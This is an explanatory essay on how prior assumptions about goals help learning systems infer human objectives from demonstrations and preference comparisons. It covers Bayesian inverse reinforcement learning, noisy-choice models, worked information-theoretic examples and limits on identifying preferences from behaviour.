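# Do built-in priors over goals and preferences help AI systems learn objectives from few examples?

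## What is a prior over goals, and what counts as learning an objective?

A prior over goals is the set of probabilities that a learner assigns to another agent's possible goals before it has seen that agent act in the case at hand. Cognitive scientists use the idea to explain how people infer intentions from brief observations of behaviour, and machine-learning researchers use it to build systems that work out what a person wants from a few examples. Both need it because a single action usually fits several goals. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) gives an example with three coloured blocks on a table. The green and red blocks are close together, and the blue one is further away. If a teacher slides the blue block up to the green one, she may want blue next to green, blue next to red, or all three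 together. If she wanted only blue next to green, she could have made that clearer by moving the green block to the blue one, away from the red. A learner that has seen only the first movement has to rely on its prior to judge which goal is most likely.

An *objective*, or goal, is what an agent is trying to bring about. Researchers usually write it as a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each state of the world or each action, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. The teacher's reward function might give 1 to any arrangement with blue beside green and 0 to everything else. A *demonstration* is a recorded example of someone carrying out the task.

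A *preference comparison* requires less of the person, who only looks at two outcomes or answers and judges which is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used comparisons because some goals are hard both to write down and to demonstrate, but people can still recognise the result they wanted. For example, nobody quite knows how to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of a robot's sensor readings, and a person cannot easily demonstrate a movement for a machine with many joints and an inhuman shape.

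*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that scores well on it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) first characterised all the reward functions for which a given pattern of behaviour is optimal, and there are generally many. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) give an example with four states. The expert's preferred action at one state leads back to that state with probability 0.4 and to each of two others with probability 0.3. A high reward at any of those three states would explain the expert's behaviour. They concluded that a learner should hold a probability distribution over reward functions instead of settling on one.

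### Bayes' rule for goals

The calculation uses two ingredients. The *prior*, P(goal), is the probability of a goal before the evidence. The *likelihood*, P(behaviour | goal), is the probability that the agent would behave as it did if it had that goal. Together they give the *posterior*, P(goal | behaviour), the probability of the goal once the evidence is in:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

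The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". We calculate the right-hand side for every candidate goal, then divide each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose an observer thinks that a passing walker wants coffee with probability 0.8 and tea with probability 0.2. The walker then makes a detour that someone who wants coffee would make with probability 0.1, and someone who wants tea with probability 0.6. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for coffee and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for tea. These sum to 0.20, so the posterior for tea is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6, and tea is now more likely than coffee. An observer who had started at 0.5 for each drink would put tea at about 0.86 after the same detour. An observer who had given tea a probability of zero would keep it at zero, however many detours the walker made.

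A prior is one explicit form of *inductive bias*, which is anything in a learner that makes it favour some conclusions over others that fit the data equally well. Gordon and desJardins quote the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. A method can imply a prior over goals without stating one. Ng and Russell's algorithm contains no stated prior, but Ramachandran and Amir proved that, when the expert's behaviour is optimal and fully specified, the algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, which concentrates each state's reward near zero.

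### Noisy choice

The likelihoods in the coffee example (0.1 and 0.6) came from nowhere. To supply them, an observer needs a model of the *planner*, the process, rational or not, that turns a person's reward function into behaviour. A perfectly rational planner makes a poor model of people, because then a single odd step would rule out a goal for good. The usual choice is a noisily rational planner, which errs sometimes and errs less often when the error would cost more. Researchers call it the Boltzmann model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it in this form, simplified here to the case where each option leads to one known outcome:

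P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here c is the option the person picked, r(c) is its reward, and the sum runs over every option c′ available to her. The number β measures how reliably she picks well. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she picks only the best option. If β is 1 and the walker has two routes, the 0.1 for a coffee-seeker means the detour is worth about 2.2 units less to her than the direct route, and the 0.6 for a tea-seeker means it is worth about 0.4 units more.

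With only two options on offer and β folded into the scale of the rewards, the same model becomes the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

This probability depends only on the difference R(A) − R(B). A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. The formula dates from 1952 and is still commonly used. For example, *RENEW* (2026) applies it to people's judgements to repair a system's learned model of how its environment works.

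Jeon and colleagues treat demonstrations and comparisons as choices from different sets of options. Someone who compares picks from the two outcomes shown. Someone who demonstrates picks, at least implicitly, from every course of action she could have taken, so a demonstration generally rules out more. They illustrate this with a small grid containing a rug and a destination. A person prefers a path around the rug to a path across it, and both paths end at the destination. The learner can infer from her answer that walking on the rug is bad, but learns nothing about the destination. A demonstration of the good path also shows that she wants to get there, since she could have gone somewhere else. To get this extra information, the learner has to guess which alternatives she had in mind, and a wrong guess leads to wrong conclusions about the reward.

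The Boltzmann model leaves out some kinds of human error. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when one clip is far better than the other. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses the model but acknowledges that it covers only unsystematic deviations from the best choice, which excludes people who consistently err in the same direction. The model also doesn't cover people who are still learning what they like, so *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds a separate assumption that the person's own estimate of the reward improves with time.

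### Where built-in structure sits, and where it comes from

A learner can start with expectations about which goals are likely, how goals produce behaviour, and which features of the world matter. These expectations are separate, so a learner can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

P(goal) encodes expectations about which goals are likely. These can be simple, as in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, which assumes that agents more often pursue nearby goals, with closeness measured by the cost of the shortest plan to each goal. They can also concern the form a goal takes. Suppose a woman walking down a street stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be erratic, she may have finished an errand on the way to somewhere else, or she may have changed her mind. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) models each possibility: one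 fixed goal pursued noisily, a goal with a stop along the way, and a goal that can change en route. All three models used the Boltzmann planner but allowed different kinds of goals. Sixteen people watched animated "aliens" move through simple mazes and rated which of three marked destinations each one was heading for. At its best setting the fixed-goal model correlated with their ratings at 0.83, the model with stops at 0.94 and the changing-goal model at 0.98. The two richer models each had an extra adjustable parameter, which helps any model fit, and participants didn't have to think up the candidate goals because the destinations were marked on the screen. Still, the gap between 0.83 and the other two correlations is large enough to suggest that people's expectations about goals have more structure than a list of destinations.

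The likelihood includes expectations about how goals produce behaviour, such as the value of β and any account of what the person believes. For example, someone who walks to an empty cupboard may well want biscuits and think they are inside. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) therefore uses separate terms for the agent's goal, its beliefs and its noisy choice of action, and infers goal and beliefs together. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise keeps its prior over rewards separate from its model of how the expert acts on them.

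The choice of features is easier to overlook because Bayes' rule has no term for it. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, which in driving might be speed and distance from other cars. The learner then only has to find the weights, which is much easier than finding an arbitrary function. But leaving a feature out has the same effect as giving zero prior probability to every goal that depends on it. Even a uniform prior, which seems neutral, involves a choice of this kind. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues gave their simulated block-movers a uniform prior by default, but it covered only 35 goals, all defined by which blocks are close together and which sit on top of others. It therefore gave zero probability to a goal such as moving the blocks gently.

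A prior can come from a designer who writes the structure down. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for a designer with no opinion about the rewards, a Laplacian for problems in which most states hardly matter, and a Beta distribution for tasks with a few clear goals and little else of value. The Beta distribution concentrates probability at the high and low ends of the reward scale. For an adventure game, they used an Ising prior, borrowed from the physics of magnets, to express the expectation that similar situations have related rewards. For example, once the player has the treasure, it no longer matters whether the door is locked.

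Evolution is another possible source. Six-month-old infants already treat simple human movements as directed at goals, according to work reviewed in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009). Liu and Spelke (2016), however, call the origins of this capacity an open question. A learner can also acquire a prior from many earlier tasks, by learning which goals tend to recur. The source matters in practice because a designer can read a handwritten prior and correct it line by line, which is much harder with expectations that a neural network has learned in training.

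### What counts as learning an objective

A learner could copy the block-moving teacher without learning her objective. It would repeat the same arm movement, so if someone moved the green block, it would push the blue one to an empty spot. Ramachandran and Amir point out that a reward function lets an agent work out new behaviour when its environment changes. Changed conditions are therefore a better test than a repeat of the demonstration, because a learner that copies the movement would then act differently from one that pursues the goal.

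The learner can pass without settling on a single answer. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that the best behaviour under uncertainty is the behaviour that is optimal for the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Suppose a waiter has watched the walker's detour and assigns a probability of 0.6 to the walker wanting tea and 0.4 to coffee. If the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, bringing tea is worth 0.6 on average. Bringing both is better if the walker would value that at 0.8 either way.

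Inferring someone's goal is also different from having it. The observer in the coffee example can conclude that the walker wants tea without wanting tea or wanting the walker to get any. The two are easy to confuse in machine learning because one often follows the other in the same system. Christiano and colleagues trained one neural network to predict which of two clips a person would prefer, and a second to act in ways that score well on those predictions. Biases in the first network affect what the system infers about the person's goals, while biases in the second affect which behaviour it learns, and so which objective it pursues in situations its training never covered. A good prior over human goals in the first network therefore does not guarantee that the second will adopt the inferred goal.

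*Few-shot* learning uses a handful of examples of a new task, typically between one and a few dozen. *Zero-shot* performance uses no examples of the new task and no training on it, though the system may receive a description. The 2017 comparison experiments by Christiano and colleagues were not few-shot by this standard, because they asked contractors for several hundred to several thousand judgements per task. The researchers reasonably considered this a small amount of feedback compared with the hours of play the agents needed.

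Those contractors were told the objective of each task in a one- or two-sentence description before they started, while the agent had to infer it from their choices. A system that performs well when given a written description shows that it can interpret and carry out a request, which is weak evidence that it could have inferred the same objective from behaviour.

Being told a goal and inferring it are not fully separate, because instructions also need interpreting. An instruction such as "do not go over the water" leaves many routes open, and Jeon and colleagues treat it as another choice, made from all the things the person could have said. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) combines instructions and actions as evidence, multiplying the prior by the probability of the instruction given the goal and then by the probability of each action. A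 precise instruction can identify the goal before anyone has moved, but if it is vague, the goal has to be narrowed down using the prior and the actions.

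## How many examples can a good prior save, and what does a wrong one cost?

A good prior reduces the number of examples a learner needs because it rules out many goals, or gives them low probability, before the learner sees any evidence. A wrong prior increases that number. We can calculate both effects with simple arithmetic, but we start with a learner that has no bias.

### Why every learner needs some bias

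*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example with eight kinds of oatmeal, each hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not. A learner sees someone taste six kinds and dislike them all, then has to predict whether she will like the other two. She may like both, neither, only the first or only the second, and all four possibilities fit the six tastings. Whatever the learner predicts, it will be right about both kinds in one case, about one kind in two cases, and about neither in one case. If the four cases are equally likely, the learner does no better on average than a coin flip. A learner that expects her to like whatever resembles the bowls she disliked would do just as well.

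This is a small instance of the no-free-lunch theorem for learning, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. Every learning method has the same expected error on cases it has not seen, when that error is averaged over all possible labellings with equal weight on each. To do better than chance, a learner has to favour some labellings over others.

The theorem implies that all learning methods are equally good only if we accept the equal weights. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that nobody has justified these weights, and that using them amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Under them, the next bowl is still fifty-fifty after six bad ones, or six million. Wolpert himself denied that all methods are equivalent in practice. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) ties a method's success to how well it is aligned with the targets that occur in the real world.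 A weaker result holds even without the equal weights. Any method that works from data alone fails in some situation where another method succeeds.

Real tasks also look very different from a random draw. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Random data rarely have a short program: the chance that a random string of bits has one at least 20 bits shorter than itself is at most about one in 500,000. Yet the researchers used trained neural networks to compress the labels of most of the real datasets they tried. They also rearranged tables, including records of airline delays, into images with no spatial structure and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. These networks still generalised well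 enough for the researchers to prove limits on their error. One general preference for simple answers can therefore serve many unrelated tasks.

These results concern labels in datasets, so they support a simplicity prior over human goals only if people's goals are also simple to describe. Even then, simplicity would not settle whether a walker wants coffee or tea. Sterkenburg and Grünwald suggest thinking of methods such as Bayes' rule as taking two inputs, the data and a set of assumptions. Learning theory can show that such a method uses its assumptions well, but that doesn't show whether a particular prior over goals suits a particular person.

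### Counting questions in bits

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose a person has one of 1,024 equally likely goals and always answers correctly. A learner shows her two outcomes and asks which is better. Her answer eliminates every goal under which she would have chosen the other outcome. If each comparison splits the remaining goals in half, the learner goes from 1,024 to 512, then 256, and reaches a single goal after 10 answers. Nine answers can't guarantee success, because they have only 512 possible combinations.

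Now give the learner a prior that spreads a probability of 0.9 over 16 goals and the remaining 0.1 over the other 1,008. Under the best plan, a goal with probability p costs about log₂(1/p) questions. Each of the 16 favoured goals has a probability of about 0.056 and costs about 4.2 bits. Each goal in the tail has a probability of about 0.0001 and costs about 13.3 bits. The average is

0.9 × 4.15 + 0.1 × 13.3 ≈ 5.1 bits

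The prior saves about half the questions on average, but makes an unusual goal harder to find than with no prior at all. The most efficient plan finds most of the goals the prior favours in 4 questions and nearly all the unusual ones in 14. The unusual goals take longer because the first few questions mainly sort through the favoured ones.

A more cautious plan starts with a question that separates the 16 favourites from everything else, then keeps halving whichever group remains. It takes 5 questions for a favourite and at most 11 for a goal in the tail, with an average of about 5.6. That is half a question more on average, but about three fewer when the person wants something unusual.

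The average of 5.1 also assumes that the prior is *calibrated*, meaning that the person's goal falls among the 16 favourites 90% of the time. A moderate error does little harm, because the prior still needs fewer bits on average than a uniform one unless the true goal is in the tail more than about 64% of the time. Raising the probability on the favourites from 0.9 to 0.999 saves only 0.15 bits when the goal is a favourite, but increases the bits needed for a tail goal from 13.3 to 19.9. The prior then does worse than a uniform one if the goal is in the tail more than about 38% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore comes from picking out a plausible group of goals, and being nearly certain about that group adds very little.

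Real people make mistakes, so each answer is worth less than a bit. If an answer is right with probability q, and errors are independent, then it carries at most

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits

At q = 0.75, this is about 0.19 bits per answer. Dividing 10 and 5.1 bits by 0.19 gives about 53 questions without the prior and 27 with it. In the Bradley–Terry model, an answer is 75% reliable when the two outcomes differ in reward by about 1.1. When they differ by 0.2, it is only 55% reliable and gives the learner almost no information.

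| Chance each answer is right | Bits per answer, at most | Questions with a uniform prior | Average with the informed prior | Informed prior, goal in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10 | 5.1 | 13.3 |
| 95% | 0.71 | 14 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 53 | 27 | 70 |
| 55% | 0.007 | 1,380 | 700 | 1,840 |

The informed prior halves the number of questions in every row. That saves 5 questions when the answers are perfect and nearly 700 when they are close to guesswork, so a prior helps most when the evidence is poor.

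All these figures are lower bounds, and real learners will need more. Few comparisons split the candidates evenly, and noisy answers can make a learner confident but never certain. People's errors also aren't independent. Someone who misunderstands a question will probably misunderstand it again, so asking her twice may add nothing.

### How quickly evidence corrects a prior

In the earlier coffee example, the observer began with a probability of 0.2 for tea, and a single detour was enough to make tea more likely than coffee. Suppose the observer instead starts with 0.98 for coffee and 0.02 for tea. Someone who wants tea is still six times as likely to make the detour as someone who wants coffee (0.6 against 0.1), so each detour multiplies the odds of tea, which start at 1 to 49, by 6. The probability of tea is 0.11 after one detour, 0.42 after two, and 0.82 after three, so the observer needs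 two more detours than before to favor tea.

This also shows why a prior matters less as data accumulate. The prior sets the starting odds, and each new observation multiplies them. After six detours, the observer who started at 0.2 gives tea a probability of 0.9999 and the one who started at 0.02 gives it 0.999, so both would bring the walker tea.

Fairly few examples can overturn even a very strong prior. An observer who began with one chance in a million for tea would need eight detours to consider it more likely than coffee, but no number of detours could raise a prior of exactly zero. The practical difference between zero and one in a million is much bigger than that between one in a million and 0.02, so a designer who wants to discourage a goal should give it a small probability instead of leaving it out.

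The calculation assumes that each detour is new evidence. If roadworks have closed the direct route, the walker will take the detour every day whatever she wants to drink, and the observer will become increasingly confident without justification. If two goals predict the same behaviour in every situation, no observation can separate them, so the prior also keeps its influence.

A standard result in learning theory shows the same fading in a more general setting. Goldblum and colleagues use it in this form:

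true error ≤ observed error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here h is the learner's chosen hypothesis, P(h) is its prior probability, n is the number of independent examples, and the inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ. A lower prior means a larger penalty, but the penalty shrinks as n grows. With δ = 0.05, the 1,024 goals from before and 100 examples, the gap between observed and true error is at most 17 percentage points for a favoured goal and 25 for one in the tail. With 10,000 examples, these limits fall to 1.7 and 2.5 points, so the prior changes the limit by less than one point.

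### When the true goal is not on the list

More data can't correct a prior that leaves out the true goal. The learner will settle on whichever candidate best fits the data, and further evidence will make it more confident in that candidate.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what "closest" means for the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each outcome a single score. If no set of scores can reproduce a person's choice probabilities, training finds the scores whose predictions differ least from them, as measured by KL divergence averaged over the pairs in the data.

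Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time. No set of scores can fit these preferences. If the data contain equal numbers of all three pairs, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score and predicts 50% for every choice. A million comparisons would make the learner very confident in these wrong predictions. The result also depends on which pairs the researchers ask about. If nearly all the questions concern A and B, the model correctly predicts 80% for that pair but scores C halfway between the two. It therefore predicts that the person will choose C over B and A over C two times in three, when they usually choose B over C and C over A.

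A learner therefore needs a way to detect when none of its candidate goals is any good. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) used the Boltzmann model to build one for a robot arm in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Researchers usually choose a fixed value for β, the model's measure of a person's reliability, but here the robot estimates it together with the goal. If the person's movement looks sensible under some candidate goal, the estimate of β for that goal is high. If the movement looks random under every candidate, β is low for all of them, and the robot can stop and ask for clarification or disregard the movement. At β = 0 every candidate predicts the movement equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged.

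The first test used demonstrations. Twelve people guided a seven-jointed robot arm to carry a cup of coffee from a shelf to just above a table, past a laptop. The robot's candidate goals were 19 weightings of three features: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When participants aimed to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right goal with high confidence. Participants then had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not among the robot's features. This time the robot spread its belief over all 19 candidates, at the lowest values of β.

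Two further tests exposed weaknesses. In one, which used a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. In the other, people tried to keep the cup close to the table, which was one of the goals the robot already had. They lowered it gradually, whereas the mathematically best movement drops straight to the table and stays there, so a single demonstration left the robot unsure. All 12 demonstrations together led it to the right goal. Low confidence can therefore mean either that a goal is missing or that the model of how people move is wrong, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish between the two.

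The researchers then studied corrections, where a person pushes the arm while it is moving. The robot has to respond almost at once, so it uses a shortcut and compares the push with the gentlest one that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Someone who wants the cup lower will push roughly straight down. If she pushes mostly sideways and the cup drops a little, she probably wasn't trying to change its height. The less efficient the push, the less the robot changes its estimate of the goal. In recordings of single pushes from another 12 people, the estimates of β were significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017).

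In the main study, 12 participants corrected the arm during four tasks. In two of them it carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in one task of each pair and lacked it in the other. Every participant used both the new method and a standard one that treats every push as informative. Error was the distance between the features of the robot's final movement and those of the correct one. The two methods performed equally well when the robot had the feature (p = 0.9991), but the new method had significantly lower error when the robot lacked it (p = 0.001). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but their ratings of how well the robot completed the task and understood what they wanted did not differ significantly.

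This last result makes sense, because the new method does not discover the missing goal. A robot with no concept of cup angle still won't learn to hold the cup upright. The method only keeps the robot from drawing a false conclusion about something else, such as the cup's height. The study was also small, used simple movements with a few features, and told participants exactly what to teach. It is good evidence that a robot can notice a gap in a short list of goals, but weaker evidence for longer lists.

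The obvious remedy is a longer list of goals, which requires few extra questions because doubling the number of equally likely goals adds only one bit of uncertainty. But a longer list makes it harder to detect that the true goal is missing. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem, since a rich enough set of goals will nearly always contain one that explains a single demonstration fairly well. The robot then needs many varied examples before every wrong goal has failed to explain at least one of them.

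### Choosing the next question

The counts so far assumed that the learner asks good questions. If each question instead tested only one of the 1,024 goals, the learner would need about 512 questions on average rather than 10. Choosing questions well matters much less when every available comparison splits the goals in half at random, because a learner that picks comparisons blindly then needs only about 11. *Active learning*, in which the learner chooses its own questions, therefore helps most when many of the possible questions would rule out few goals.

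Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study this question for the comparisons that developers use to train language models. A learner has a large pool of paired answers and can pay people to judge some of them. It aims to predict which answer people prefer in every pair. For each pair it keeps a *confidence interval*, a range that probably contains the true difference in reward between the two answers. Zhao and Jun argue that many existing methods waste questions by asking about the pair with the widest interval. Suppose the interval for one pair runs from +1 to +5, and for another from −0.3 to +0.7. The first is four times as wide, but it lies entirely above zero, so the learner already knows which answer people prefer. It doesn't yet know this for the second pair, because that interval includes zero.

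Their simpler method scores each pair by how far its interval would have to shrink before it no longer contained zero, which is equal to

half the interval's width − the size of the estimated difference

The first pair scores 2 − 3 = −1, and the second scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The method queries the pair with the highest score.

Zhao and Jun work out the saving for a simple case with d unrelated pairs. The true difference in reward is 1 for all but one pair, and a small number ε for the last. The number of judgements needed to settle a pair is proportional to one over the square of its difference, so the last pair needs about 1/ε² and the others only a few each. A method designed to keep all the intervals equally narrow uses as many judgements on every pair as on the hardest one, roughly d/ε² in total. Zhao and Jun's method drops the easy pairs early and needs roughly d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs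 and ε = 0.1, this is 200 judgements instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They designed the example to show the largest contrast, and the advantage disappears if all the pairs are equally hard.

They also prove a lower bound on the number of judgements that any reliable method needs. Their second, more elaborate method comes close to this bound in its main term, up to a constant that grows as people's preferences become more clear-cut. The guarantee requires data that the learner did not select in response to earlier answers, so the method finishes by asking its main set of questions again.

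Zhao and Jun tested the simpler method on a public dataset of human judgements about chatbot answers, collected by the AI company Anthropic. Averaged over 50 runs, with 50 new judgements in each batch, it predicted unseen preferences more accurately than random choice and four other selection methods. They then used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, with two other reward models as judges. Their method again did better, but some confidence intervals included zero, so the practical gain over the best alternatives may be small.

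A test of the second method on artificial data showed that the pairs nearest to a tie are not always the best ones to ask about. The pool contained 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, and the hard pairs all varied in much the same way. A popular method that always picks the pair nearest to a tie chose mostly hard pairs. It learned little about anything else and did much worse than the other methods, including random choice.

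An informed prior can also help an observer choose questions, by showing which goals are worth telling apart. This makes a wrong prior more harmful. An observer who is nearly sure that the walker wants coffee will ask whether she takes milk, and her answer will reveal little about whether she wants tea instead.

Active learning also does not fix a missing goal. Zhao and Jun assume that some setting of their model describes the person's preferences correctly. If none does, the fitted scores depend on which pairs the data contain, as with the circle of A, B and C, so a learner that picks its own questions influences which wrong answer it reaches.

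## Which ambiguities about a person's goals remain however much behaviour is observed?

Even with a complete list of candidate goals and unlimited data, a learner may fail to work out what a person wants. Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. If we double every reward, or add 10 to all of them, the best actions stay the same, so a learner doesn't need to tell these reward functions apart. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, follow earlier work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh in treating this kind of ambiguity as separate and unproblematic.

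Some reward functions agree in every situation the learner has seen but disagree elsewhere. Suppose a driver in an old van never exceeds the speed limit. She may care about the limit, or she may be in a hurry and unable to go any faster. We can find out by putting her in a faster car. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this ambiguity disappears if the learner sees the best behaviour under every possible set of dynamics (the rules for what each action leads to). Fewer can be enough for some purposes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that the inferred reward carries over to new environments if the observed environments differ enough (technically, if their transition matrices are linearly independent). In a game, the other players are part of the environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that one fixed pair of strategies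 can leave a player's reward undetermined, even if the learner only needs to predict how that player would best respond to others.

These remedies assume that the driver is good at getting what she wants. If she might not be, seeing her in more cars may not help, because each new action could reflect either a preference or a mistake.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof about two possible worlds that would produce exactly the same records of a person but in which the right action differs. A procedure that uses only the records must choose each action with the same probability in both worlds. If it picks the right action with probability 0.7 in one, it can do so with probability at most 0.3 in the other. Its error rate in the worse of the two worlds is therefore at least a half, however long the records are. The proof applies only if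 such a pair of worlds exists, so it doesn't by itself make preferences impossible to learn. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such a pair always exists for human beings.

### Behaviour as a planner and a reward

They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a *policy*, a complete rule for what to do in every situation. The learner sees only the policy. A planner–reward pair is compatible with it if p(R) equals that policy. To set aside the problem of limited data, they assume the learner already knows the policy perfectly, and so can predict everything the person will do.

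Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The one-line proof is that, for any policy, there is a planner that returns that policy whatever reward function it is given.

Suppose a woman visits a café every morning and every evening, and always orders coffee. Here are five explanations:

| Explanation | Planner | Rewards | Best drinks to bring her (morning, evening) |
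|---|---|---|---|
| Evening habit | Picks the better drink in the morning and repeats it in the evening | 1 for morning coffee, 1 for evening tea, 0 otherwise | Coffee, tea |
| Greedy | Picks the better drink each time | 1 for coffee, 0 for tea | Coffee, coffee |
| Indifferent | Orders coffee whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Anti-greedy | Picks the worse drink each time | −1 for coffee, 0 for tea | Tea, tea |
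| Reversed habit | Picks the worse drink in the morning and repeats it in the evening | −1 for morning coffee, −1 for evening tea, 0 otherwise | Tea, coffee |

All five explanations predict that she will have coffee twice a day for ever, yet each of the four possible combinations of drinks is best under at least one of them. Armstrong and Mindermann call the greedy, indifferent and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. These pairs fit any policy, because we can always assume that the person is rewarded for whatever she did, or that she is punished for it and seeks punishment.

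Asking her would not remove the ambiguity, because her answer is also behaviour. A planner that orders coffee whatever she values could also produce the words "I'd rather have had tea" whatever she values. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's accounts of their own values change with things as trivial as the order of the questions. Her beliefs allow further explanations of what she does, since she may think the evening coffee is decaffeinated. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem to beliefs by examining which actions remain possible when behaviour only partly reveals an agent's model of the world.

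These ambiguities also arise in less contrived models. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies hidden bias in people who interact with AI systems. It proves that a biased and an unbiased model can generate recorded histories with the same distribution, however long they run, because the next observation is equally likely under both models given the same history and next action.

If a helper knows the policy but nothing about the planner, we can measure how badly it could do by its *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward it achieves. In the evening, rewards range from −1 to 1, so the largest possible regret is 2, when the helper brings a drink worth −1 and the other was worth 1. A helper that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1, whichever drink is the good one, and no strategy guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general result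 from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. For any policy the helper follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the maximum. This result covers only the worst case and doesn't show how often a helper would meet a person with such a reward function.

The bound was the less original part of the argument. NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, published reviews of an earlier draft. One reviewer advised the researchers to emphasise the bound less and their claim about simplicity more.

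### Why the simplest explanation does not help

A preference for simple answers usually makes learning possible despite results of this kind, as it did for the real-world datasets in the previous section. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't help here, because a planner that seeks out the worst drink isn't needlessly complicated if we again measure complexity by the length of the shortest program.

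Giving the reward in any compatible pair to its planner recovers the policy, so the description of a pair can't be much shorter than that of the policy alone. The degenerate pairs come close to this minimum because we can build each one by adding a few lines of code to the policy, however complicated the person is. For the indifferent pair, we add an instruction to follow the policy whatever the reward is, and set every reward to zero. For the greedy pair, we give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does, and add an instruction to pick the action with the largest reward.

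A sensible explanation probably needs more information, because it has to specify which of the person's actions were mistakes and how large those mistakes were. For example, in one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of this bias would include how strong it is in each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Much of this information is not in the behaviour, since people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same acts differently, and in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

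Suppose the sensible pair takes just 20 more bits to describe than a degenerate one. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability for every extra bit, so it makes the degenerate pair about a million times more likely. Both pairs predict the same behaviour, so observing more behaviour will not change this ratio.

This step is a conjecture, because Armstrong and Mindermann can't prove that the sensible pair is more complex when nobody has a formal definition of "sensible". The reversed pair is a problem even without the conjecture. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the description, so a simplicity prior can't distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

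Program length also depends on the programming language. The argument fails in a language invented to give the sensible pair the code "0" and every rival a code millions of characters long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict it to "reasonable" languages, in which the operations above (attaching a zero reward, picking the largest number, inserting two minus signs) add at most a small constant c to the length of a description. They do not calculate c for any real language. The reviewer who praised the claim about simplicity also objected that the draft set no upper limit on such a constant. If the constant were large enough, a huge number of pairs would count as "among the simplest", and the inclusion of the degenerate ones would mean little. The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold.

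I think the objection weakens the theorem more than the conclusion.

We can avoid this conclusion by choosing a language with short names for human wants and weaknesses, but that choice builds in the information about people that simplicity was supposed to make unnecessary.

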